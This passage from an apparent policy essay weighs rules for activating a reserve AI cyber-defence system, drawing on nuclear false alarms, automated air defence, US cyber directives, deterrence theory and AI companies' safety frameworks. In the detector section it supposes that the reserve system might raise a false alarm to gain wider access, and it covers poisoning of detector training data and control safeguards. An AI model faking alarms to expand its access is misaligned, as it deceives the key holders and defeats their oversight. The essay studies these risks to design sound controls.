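| 4 times a false activation | 20% | Hold back | Activate |
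| 20 times a false activation | 4.8% | Activate | Activate |

An authority that followed the second row would activate the systems on a single alarm, and about ten of every eleven activations would respond to false alarms.

The formula compares activating now with never activating, but the authority may be able to wait for the second detector. Suppose one alarm has sounded and a missed attack is twenty times as harmful as a false activation. Waiting is still better if the delay would do less than about half the harm of missing the attack. If a missed attack is a hundred times as harmful as a false activation, waiting is better only if the delay would do less than about 9 per cent of the harm of missing the attack. So even an authority with a very low threshold should often wait a few minutes for a second source, though seldom for a day if the intruder is spreading quickly.

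These results depend on figures that nobody has for AI attacks. If attacks occurred in 1 of every 100 periods instead of 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of an attack. An alarm during an international crisis is therefore much more likely to be real than the same alarm in a quiet week. The detectors may also share a weakness. If one false alarm in ten came from a fault that set off both, two alarms would mean only about a 47 per cent chance of an attack.

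M should count only the harm that activation would prevent, so it depends on how reliable the system is. If the system stops an attack only half the time, M is halved, and an attack twenty times as harmful as a false activation counts as only ten times as harmful. The threshold then rises to 9.1 per cent, and a single alarm is no longer quite enough to justify activation.

The formula is easiest to abuse through the estimate of M. An official who claims that a missed attack could destroy the country can push the threshold close to zero, and almost any rumour would then justify activation. One defence is to consider the worst case for F as well, since a program that could defeat a catastrophic attacker might be able to cause a catastrophe itself. Another is to agree on the ratio before an emergency, with the hospitals taking part, because they would suffer much of the harm from either mistake.

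### Four nuclear false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have produced several false alarms of the kind that the calculation describes. The times in the table are approximate.

| Date | Signal | Time available | What prevented action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | American computers showed a large Soviet missile attack | About six minutes until satellite data failed to confirm it | Satellites and radars saw no missiles, and tension was low |
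| 3 June 1980 | American screens showed a changing number of Soviet missiles | A few minutes | The numbers made no sense, and other sensors saw nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five American missiles | Minutes, before ground radars could check | The duty officer distrusted the new system and the small number |
| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar saw a rocket rising off Norway | Under ten minutes, by most accounts | Operators saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia |

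In the 1979 incident, a technician put a training tape simulating a full-scale attack into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. A memorandum to the president, published by the National Security Archive, records that the computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Staff at the warning centre then contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles.

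In June 1980, a faulty chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. Wright (2016) describes this and other computer problems in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* reports that the screens showed 2 missiles, then none, then 200. The same kind of warning occurred three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews started their engines before officers identified the mistake.

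During one of these alarms, a military assistant telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, in which the assistant first reported some 250 missiles. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it in June 1980.

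The Soviet officer in 1983 was Stanislav Petrov. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) recounts that the system gave the warning its highest level of confidence, with a siren and a flashing red screen. Petrov thought the odds of a real attack were even, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm. The 1995 rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly opened his nuclear briefcase, although some analysts doubt that Russia came close to launching.

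In all four cases, people looked beyond the first alarm and considered another sensor, the rocket's course, or how odd it would be to attack with only five missiles. Extra signatures from people who had seen only the same screen would have helped much less. The American forces in 1979 also took steps they could undo, such as boarding aircraft, while they waited for the warning to be checked. But all four alarms were false, so they cannot show how often the same caution would make a government respond too late to a real attack.

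The ratio of F to M is also different for nuclear retaliation and AI defence. Launching missiles on warning would not save cities already under attack, so waiting mainly risks losing some of the missiles. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. F is therefore far larger than M, and a launch should require near certainty. An AI system that removed an intruder could prevent much of the damage, so M would be larger relative to F, and evidence far too weak for a nuclear launch could be enough to justify activating the system.

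### Finding out who is attacking

Identifying an attacker usually takes much longer than detecting an attack. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea less than four weeks after hackers damaged Sony Pictures' computers in November 2014. Britain and the United States took nearly eight months to blame Russia for the NotPetya attack of June 2017, which spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, since governments also delay announcements for diplomatic reasons.

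Early guesses about who is behind an attack can be wrong. In February 1998, intruders entered American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had helped them. Attackers can also plant false evidence. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code that made it look like the work of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers.

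When an attack uses AI, investigators must identify the model as well as any person directing it. Attribution may be faster when the attacker uses a developer's own service. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The company had noticed the activity in September and needed about ten days to map it, with the advantage of running the model on its own servers. OpenAI also had its own records, and still took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents. An attacker who used a stolen or freely available model would leave no such records.

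The authority can often act before anyone has solved this problem. The hospital can isolate an infected computer as soon as it knows that an intruder is there. Staff can tell whether the intruder is adapting to the hospital's defences from how it behaves, which they may learn within hours. They need to know who is responsible only when the response would affect somebody else, such as a foreign government or the owner of a server from which the attack seems to come. Participants in RAND's exercise had trouble choosing a response because many of their options would have affected others in this way. An activation rule can therefore permit defence without attribution inside networks whose owners have consented, and require much stronger evidence for anything beyond them.

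### Automatic air defence

Navies and armies have long given machines advance permission to fire when an attack might leave no time for a human decision. Eisenhower's delegation and the Soviet Perimeter system are the nuclear examples, but militaries have more experience with air defence. In the more restrictive modes of Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, the crew must approve each shot. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at any object that fits criteria the captain has set beforehand, such as speed, height and direction, unless somebody stops it. The captain can choose this mode when many missiles might arrive at once and switch back afterwards.

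A human decision to fire is not always a safeguard. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew believed it was descending towards them.

The Patriot air defence system made nearly the opposite errors in 2003. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and colleagues note that people kept the final authority to fire in both cases, but trusted incorrect signals from the automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In the Tornado case, the system classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

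A Pentagon advisory board later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate would eventually lead to a death. A system that guards thousands of hospital computers would have the same problem, because almost everything it examined would be harmless.

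Horowitz and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for surrendering judgment to a machine. In experiments with flight simulators, people who had a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems that the aid did not report, and they followed it even when their training suggested danger. People can also trust a machine too little. In other experiments, people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing each make a mistake. After one false activation, key holders might therefore ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

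### Directive 3000.09 and its waiver

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the closest existing rule to an approval procedure for autonomous systems. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires realistic testing, trained operators, and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, including the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot.

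The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". The companies' safety frameworks lack an activation exception of this kind. Breaking Defense reported that no programme was then known to have needed the senior review, but outsiders could not tell whether none had met the criteria or the department had used the waiver. Congress has since partly addressed this problem. According to AGORA's summary of the law, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. An AI reserve should have a similar notice requirement, but with a much shorter deadline, because the system could do damage within hours.

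In 2026 the administration moved towards faster approval. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, concerns the use of AI across the national security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the department has finished the revision.

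AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. But a week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to express concern about the danger to American troops and allies if a quick revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

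The military has also changed its guidance on choosing targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version approved in April envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The passage therefore describes the future, but the arrangement is the one that failed in the Patriot units, where people watched a machine they had learned to trust.

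A government can require decision-makers to consider the risk of waiting, as Hegseth did in a memo on defence against drones that he signed on 28 September. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Officials can give interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November. The memo speeds up the supply of equipment but does not change the rules for using it.

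Time-limited approval would suit an AI reserve well. Requiring officials to sign a written explanation when they refuse, but not when they approve, is riskier because it makes approval easier. A fairer rule would require the same explanation for both.

Directive 3000.09 would not settle the hospital case anyway, because it applies to the armed forces and excludes capabilities for cyberspace operations, which have had their own rules.

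### Authority over cyber operations

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and a leak made it public the next year. The directive required the president's approval for cyber operations that were reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage to property or retaliation against the United States. Several departments had to consider a proposed operation first, and military commanders complained that this took too long.

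PPD-20 also had an emergency exception that let the head of a department with the necessary powers act against an imminent threat or an attack in progress when there was no time to get the president's approval. The action had to be nonlethal and no larger or longer than needed to reduce the threat. This is close to a model rule for activating an AI reserve because it has a trigger, a named decision-maker and limits on the response. Its weakness is that one official judged whether all the conditions held.

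President Trump replaced PPD-20 in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The text is classified, but officials have said it lets the president delegate defined authority to the Secretary of Defense, who can approve time-sensitive operations without taking each one through the White House. Supporters argue that opportunities in cyberspace disappear quickly and that the old process wasted them. Critics worry that military commanders may overlook diplomatic costs, especially when an operation passes through computers in an allied country. The Biden administration reviewed the policy in 2022 and reportedly kept most of the delegation while giving other departments more say. Because so much is secret, it is hard to judge whether the change improved decisions or only increased the number of operations.

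In 2018, Congress separately authorized the military to take proportionate action to disrupt an active, systematic and continuing campaign of cyberattacks against the United States by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Somebody must first attribute the campaign to one of these governments, so this provision would not help against a rogue AI or an unidentified attacker. None of these authorities covers a private company, so the engineers in the hospital case could not rely on them.

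### Whether an AI may be the trigger

If an attack spreads within seconds, only a machine can notice it in time. Defenders already let firewalls do this. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that AI could also give leaders longer to respond by processing warning data faster, but that greater reliance on it may increase the risks from false alarms and missed attacks.

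Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, illustrates the danger with the 1979 incident. An AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the data to discover the mistake. Whether an AI would have made this mistake, however, depends on where it got its information. The false data appeared in the central computer but not at the distant radars, so an AI with its own connection to the radar sites might have noticed the disagreement. An AI that received everything through the central computer could not have noticed it, however intelligent it was.

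A detector would also be difficult to train. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a machine learning system on. Large attacks by AI have been even rarer, so developers would have to simulate them. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that a detector trained on simulations may learn patterns that occur only in the simulations. An enemy could also tamper with the training data so that the detector raised a false alarm or ignored a real attack.

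The held-back system is an especially poor choice of detector. The same mistake about the network could lead it to report an attack that did not exist and to damage the machines it was supposed to defend. If it had goals that wider access would serve, it could raise an alarm to get that access. At least one detector should therefore use a different model and data source, and a different organisation should run it.

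The Arms Control Association recommends that governments keep early-warning systems separate from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to carry information between them. This would stop a warning error from passing automatically into the authorisation system. For an AI reserve, the detector could summon the key holders and display its evidence, but it could not give the reserve system new credentials. The Patriot cases suggest that the person in between also needs information other than the detector's conclusion. That person could phone a hospital ward to ask whether its computers were behaving strangely, much as NORAD's staff contacted the radar sites.

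### Limited and general permission

The owner could still let an AI detector start some actions by itself. In the threshold formula, an action that staff can easily reverse has a small F, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. The ratios below are invented, and M in each row is the harm that row's action would prevent.

| Permission | F compared with M | Threshold | Evidence that would be enough |
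|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate ten office computers in a consenting hospital for an hour | 1 to 99 | 1% | One alarm |
| Change settings on servers throughout that hospital | 1 to 4 | 20% | Two independent alarms |
| Enter a network whose owner has not consented | 1 to 1 | 50% | Two independent alarms, with legal authority |
| Release a program that copies itself | 9 to 1 | 90% | Two alarms, but only if they are truly independent |

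A limited delegation would cover only actions like the one in the first row. The hospital would agree in advance to let the system defend the hospital's own network for a few hours, using steps that staff could undo. If the alarm were false, some office staff would lose an hour's work. If it were real, the isolation would slow the intruder while people collected the evidence needed for the more dangerous steps.

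Even this permission could cause serious harm if the system used it repeatedly. Isolating one computer is reversible, but isolating every computer in an intensive care unit could kill a patient before anyone reconnected the machines. An attacker who learned the rule might set off alarms on purpose to make the system disconnect the hospital's own computers. The hospital should therefore limit how many machines the system may isolate in total as well as in each action, and exclude equipment that keeps patients alive. It should also require a person's approval to isolate any more once the system reaches the total limit.

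Supporters of a general permission could reply that nobody can list every useful action beforehand. An intruder that knew the limits would work outside them, for example from a supplier's network that the system could not enter. The military's complaints about PPD-20 show that a restrictive process can also cause defenders to miss opportunities. These are good reasons to prepare broader permissions and practise obtaining them quickly, but weaker reasons to grant them before any alarm, when the authority does not know who is attacking or what the system will need to do. Someone given permission in advance can also pass it to others, as Admiral Felt did when he gave his subordinates his nuclear authority.

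A limited delegation also requires a second decision when the permission expires. By then, staff may have compared the alarm with data from other hospitals, and engineers will have seen how the system behaved on the first few machines. The key holders can revise their estimates of *p* and F before they allow anything more. Under a general permission, the whole response would depend on estimates made before the attack.

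## Whether a reserve creates pressure to activate first

A limited delegation restricts what an AI system may do during an attack, but a rival government may not know about the limits or believe they are real. If two governments each hold a powerful system in reserve, each might activate its own because it expects the other to do so first, even if neither wants to use it. The reserves could then cause an emergency, although they were meant for responding to one. Nobody has observed such a contest between AI reserves, so the argument depends on theories of nuclear war, the history of 1914, and the behaviour of AI companies that fear being overtaken.

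### Acting because the other side might

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1958) gave the problem its standard form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, where he asked whether a small fear of attack on each side could grow until both had a reason to strike. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

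Two governments with AI reserves could be in the same position. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one government, and the scores are the same for its rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival activates |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Government activates | 2 | 1 |

Both governments do best if both hold back. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected score is then 3*q* for holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for activating. Holding back is therefore better when *q* is above 50 per cent.

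Now suppose that being late is a disaster, scored −4 instead of 0. Holding back is then better only if 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*) is greater than 1 + *q*, which requires *q* to be above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. A government that saw a 20 per cent chance of its rival activating would do better to activate first, although it would still prefer that neither side did.

Mutual trust can solve this problem, because neither government gains by activating if it is confident that the other will hold back. Trust would not help if activating alone scored 4, more than mutual restraint. Each government would then want to activate regardless of what the other did, a situation known as the prisoner's dilemma.

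Like the calculation for an alarm, this one compares the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of acting too late, but here the probability of being too late depends partly on how frightened the rival is. Schelling found that the two governments' fears need not keep increasing each other if both sides are rational and know the odds. Suppose being late scores −4 and each government has a 10 per cent chance of activating by accident. That is below the critical level of about 17 per cent, so neither has a reason to move first, and each can work out that the other has none either. If one government's chance of an accident were 20 per cent, its rival should activate at once. The accident-prone government would know this and should activate too, so the outcome changes suddenly from mutual restraint to mutual activation once one government's chance of an accident passes the critical level.

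Fear builds up gradually if it makes mistakes more likely. Schelling's examples are a nervous man with a gun, and a warning system whose owner makes it more sensitive when an attack seems more likely. The more sensitive system produces more false alarms, which give the other side more to fear.

Suppose each government starts with a 5 per cent chance of mistaken activation, and nervousness adds half the chance it sees of its rival making the same mistake. The figure rises to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and settles at 10. If nervousness adds four-fifths instead of half, the figure passes 17 per cent by the fifth round and heads towards 25. By then, both governments have a rational motive to activate in addition to their nervousness. A crisis could therefore stay stable or escalate sharply depending on how strongly each government reacts to the other's alertness, which neither can measure well.

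### Arsenals that exist only as plans

An AI reserve resembles, in some ways, a nuclear arsenal that a country has dismantled but could rebuild. In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell argued that the knowledge of how to rebuild, which makes permanent abolition impossible, could also help keep abolition stable by deterring attack. A government that secretly made bombs and threatened its neighbours would know that those neighbours could soon make their own, so it would gain little by cheating.

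Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with some. He had once said that Switzerland didn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. He expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen other countries to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding them, with practice drills and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack. He thought a government that feared a major war would start rebuilding because it would assume other responsible governments were doing so.

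The first country to finish a few weapons might use them to destroy its rivals' factories while it continued to build more. Or it might threaten to attack unless its rivals let its inspectors search for their laboratories and hidden material. Schelling pointed out that either action would be in self-defence. He also mentioned that the rivals might instead agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection, but he was much less confident that they would.

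Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling exaggerated what a few bombs could achieve. He worked on nuclear disarmament at the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, and argued that countries lose wars when their armies are defeated, which small numbers of nuclear weapons are poor at doing. Countries that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted this already, and would have arranged a quick conventional response to cheating. He conceded that every responsible government would have a plan to rebuild its nuclear weapons, but argued that it would weigh the consequences before using the plan, so the urge to pre-empt would not be irresistible.

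His point about military value is useful because rivals have little reason to hurry if the first side to rebuild gains little. His point about enforcement is weaker because it assumes that governments have already built the trust and institutions that would prevent a race, and governments with AI reserves have no such arrangement. Schelling's essay describes what frightened governments might do but does not estimate how often they would do it.

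### Mobilisation in 1914

Schelling's historical example of a dangerous race to get ready was the summer of 1914. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he described how the European powers had planned to call up millions of reservists and move them to the frontiers by rail. An army that started first could attack while its enemy was still assembling, so each government had reason to hurry. The timetables were so intricate that a government could hardly stop halfway, and one that tried might leave its troops unable to fight.

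On 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II of Russia tried to limit mobilisation to the districts facing Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial call-up would disrupt a full one, and the next day he ordered full mobilisation. Germany's war plan required defeating France before Russia was ready, so Germany could not let Russia finish mobilising. It declared war on Russia on 1 August.

Some historians doubt that the leaders lost control in this way. Marc Trachtenberg argues that they understood general mobilisation would mean war, and that Russia's leaders ordered it because they had come to believe war was unavoidable. If he is right, the timetables explain the speed of the final days better than they explain why the war happened. The example is still a warning about all-or-nothing plans. An AI reserve that could only be fully on or fully off would give a cautious leader the same poor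 choice the Tsar had.

### What carries over to AI

The comparison depends on how much a government gains by activating first, whether its rivals can see the activation, and whether the government can undo it. The judgements about AI in this table are rough because nobody has tested them in a crisis.

| | Gain from going first | Visible to rivals | Can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation in 1914 | Large, in the generals' opinion | Yes | Only with great disorder |
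| Rebuilding nuclear weapons | Large for Schelling, small for Bollfrass | Not always | Yes, until someone uses them |
| AI that defends its owner's networks | Small | Rarely | Usually |
| AI that can attack or copy itself | Unknown, perhaps large | Rarely at first | Perhaps not |

If the company's model only removed intruders from hospitals that had invited it, a rival government would lose nothing and have no reason to respond. However, the same model could find flaws in the rival's networks, and even defensive work can threaten an attacker's plans. An intelligence agency may have kept a list of unrepaired flaws for use in a war. If another country's AI began to repair thousands of them, the agency might want to use the rest while it still could. The agency would have less reason to hurry if it had other ways in, or if its government had no plans for a war.

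At the extreme, some writers expect that powerful AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, the lasting ability to get its way against every rival. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that this may not be possible. The leading country would have to be confident that its rivals could not do it unacceptable harm in return, which is hard when several of them have nuclear weapons. But a rival that feared such an advantage might act on that fear even if it was mistaken.

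In 1914, governments could see reservists reporting for duty, but an AI system can start work inside a data centre that looks no different. A rival may not notice a precautionary activation, which avoids one source of panic, but a government also cannot easily prove that its system is idle. Schelling noted a similar conflict in nuclear planning, where preparations in a crisis should be hard to notice, so that they don't alarm the enemy, but also visible enough that the enemy can tell when nobody is making them. No AI reserve could meet both requirements without some form of inspection.

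Being able to stop the system only partly reduces the pressure to activate first. An owner that can undo a mistake has less to lose by activating, so it may do so on weaker evidence. A reversible activation reassures a rival only if the rival knows it is reversible. The rival may see that the system is running without knowing that the owner plans to switch it off in an hour.

Schelling preferred existing arsenals to ones that could be rebuilt. His preference suggests that an AI system already working under known limits might be less alarming than an idle one, since nobody would have to race to switch it on. The restricted release of models such as Claude Mythos Preview is closer to keeping a system at work than to holding it in a sealed reserve. But it gives more people access to the model and does not remove the fear that the developer is holding back a stronger one.

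### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the fear of a rival's AI to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that a country trying to gain control of the world through AI should expect others to sabotage its project. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed this threat already existed, and wanted governments to make it more predictable through clear warnings, better communication, and data centres built far from cities.

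The threat of sabotage could make a government hesitate to start a dangerous project. But three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate, so it does not have to guess its enemy's intentions. Sabotage has to happen before the rival's AI is ready, so a government must act on a forecast, and if it waits for certainty it may be too late.

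In 2025, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised the related problem that spies may not be able to tell how close a project is to success. They might miss a sudden advance or mistake an ordinary research programme for a bid for dominance. A wrong guess could lead one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres.

Sabotage may delay a project without ending it. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret. The people and knowledge behind an AI project would usually survive an attack on its computers, and its sponsors might become more determined to finish it.

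The threat of sabotage adds to the pressure that Schelling described, because a government that expects a rival to disable its reserve system has a reason to use the system while it still works. Threatening a finished model held in reserve is more dangerous than threatening only the training of a new and more powerful one, because during training the owner has nothing to activate yet. Supporters of MAIM can fairly reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, and that known rules are better than surprise.

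### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest explore another approach, in which the United States would reassure its rivals instead of threatening them. They criticize defenders of sabotage for assuming that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence, without considering how a state might earn that trust. They ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI made it able to. The aim is to discourage rivals from attacking first, so the policy would serve American interests too.

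The United States might have much more to gain from breaking a promise once it had become dominant, and its leaders or their intentions might change. Spending money to show good faith would not solve the first problem, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would also want to avoid an early war and would pay the same sum.

A penalty for breaking the promise is more convincing, but it has to be large enough to matter to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant country might take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival. Another idea is a switch that would cut power to important military data centres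 when it detected an American first strike, but an enemy could forge the signal and disarm the United States.

Weaker measures may be enough if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival government sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could ever give one country a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it first if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 10 per cent. If reassurance halved the last figure, the combined chance would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest consider partial reassurance worthwhile.

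Attempts to reassure rivals can also alarm them. Patell and Guest warn that if the Pentagon suddenly tightened Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, other countries might conclude that it had secretly developed something new. A government that announced strict controls on an AI reserve would reveal that it had one. It would do better to publish the controls before a crisis gave rivals a reason to look for a hidden meaning.

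### The same pressure in company rules

Companies fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead, although they do not have to fear a military attack from one another. Two of the leading developers address the fear of falling behind in their safety rules. Those rules cover developing and releasing models, not emergency reserves, but releasing a model is one way of letting it act more widely.

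Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. This provision is in the section on marginal risk, meaning the risk OpenAI's model would add to what is already in the world. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

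OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a competitor's public model will write an attack program for anyone, blocking the same request may inconvenience defenders without stopping many attackers. This reasoning works when the competitor's model is already available, but the framework also covers a competitor that has only developed such a model, while OpenAI's summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only a release. A model that only the competitor can use doesn't help attackers, so it should not be a reason for OpenAI to weaken its own safeguards.

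Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision. The conditions address part of the concern about a race to the bottom, since a company that must remain safer than its competitor can't match that competitor's worst practice. But the least careful developer would still influence everyone else's minimum. Misjudgement could make this worse. If two companies have equally strong safeguards, but each underrates the other's because it can see only some of them, each might lower its own, believing it was still safer. Each reduction would then give the other company a reason to make another. The requirement to confirm the facts is meant to prevent this, but a company can hardly confirm them without information from its competitor.

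The provision may change when OpenAI publishes the revision it promised in August. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said much of the framework dated from 2023. In a briefing quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also cited competitors as a reason for urgency, speaking of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He was arguing for stronger safety work, so a competitor's progress does not always push a company towards weaker rules.

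Under the policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause development if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that when a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to study the strongest models and influence how others use them.

The promise is now weakest when the race is closest, which is also when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. If three companies were level and each would pause only with a clear lead, none would pause, even if all three thought a pause was wise. Anthropic might not have kept its old promise in such a race either, and it can reasonably say that an honest condition is better than a pledge it expects to break. But the old pledge could have reassured competitors who believed it, and a conditional one gives them less reason to hold back.

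The companies' recent conduct suggests that the pressure is real but can be resisted. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and acknowledged in November that its new requirements slow its releases. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that OpenAI paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Neither company waited for the other. Both were large and well funded, however, and pauses of a few weeks are only a mild test of whether companies can resist the pressure.

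OpenAI now wants common rules so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, that would require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom notes that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. It is right that a company cannot solve the competitive problem alone, but a shared threshold would reassure competitors only if they could trust one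 another's measurements.

### Ways to reduce the pressure

A built-in delay could remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose both governments' systems need a day to start, and each government can see the other's system starting. A government that held back would then have time to respond, so it would score 1 instead of −4 if its rival moved first. Holding back would be better if the rival also held back and no worse if the rival activated, so neither government would need to trust the other's intentions.

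The result depends on each government being able to see the delay. Schelling observed that two sides can inspect each other's warning equipment but not the instructions about how long to wait before acting on a warning. A delay written into software would be similarly hard to check, and the owner could keep another copy without it. Waiting also exposes the reserve to attack. Schelling worried about proposals to store warheads away from their missiles, because an enemy could then disable the weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. An AI system that needed a key from one building and computers in another would have the same weakness.

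A delay would also defeat the purpose of a reserve if it stopped the system from isolating infected hospital computers. The delay should therefore apply only to actions outside networks whose owners have consented. A rival has most reason to fear those actions, and the key holders usually need more evidence for them.

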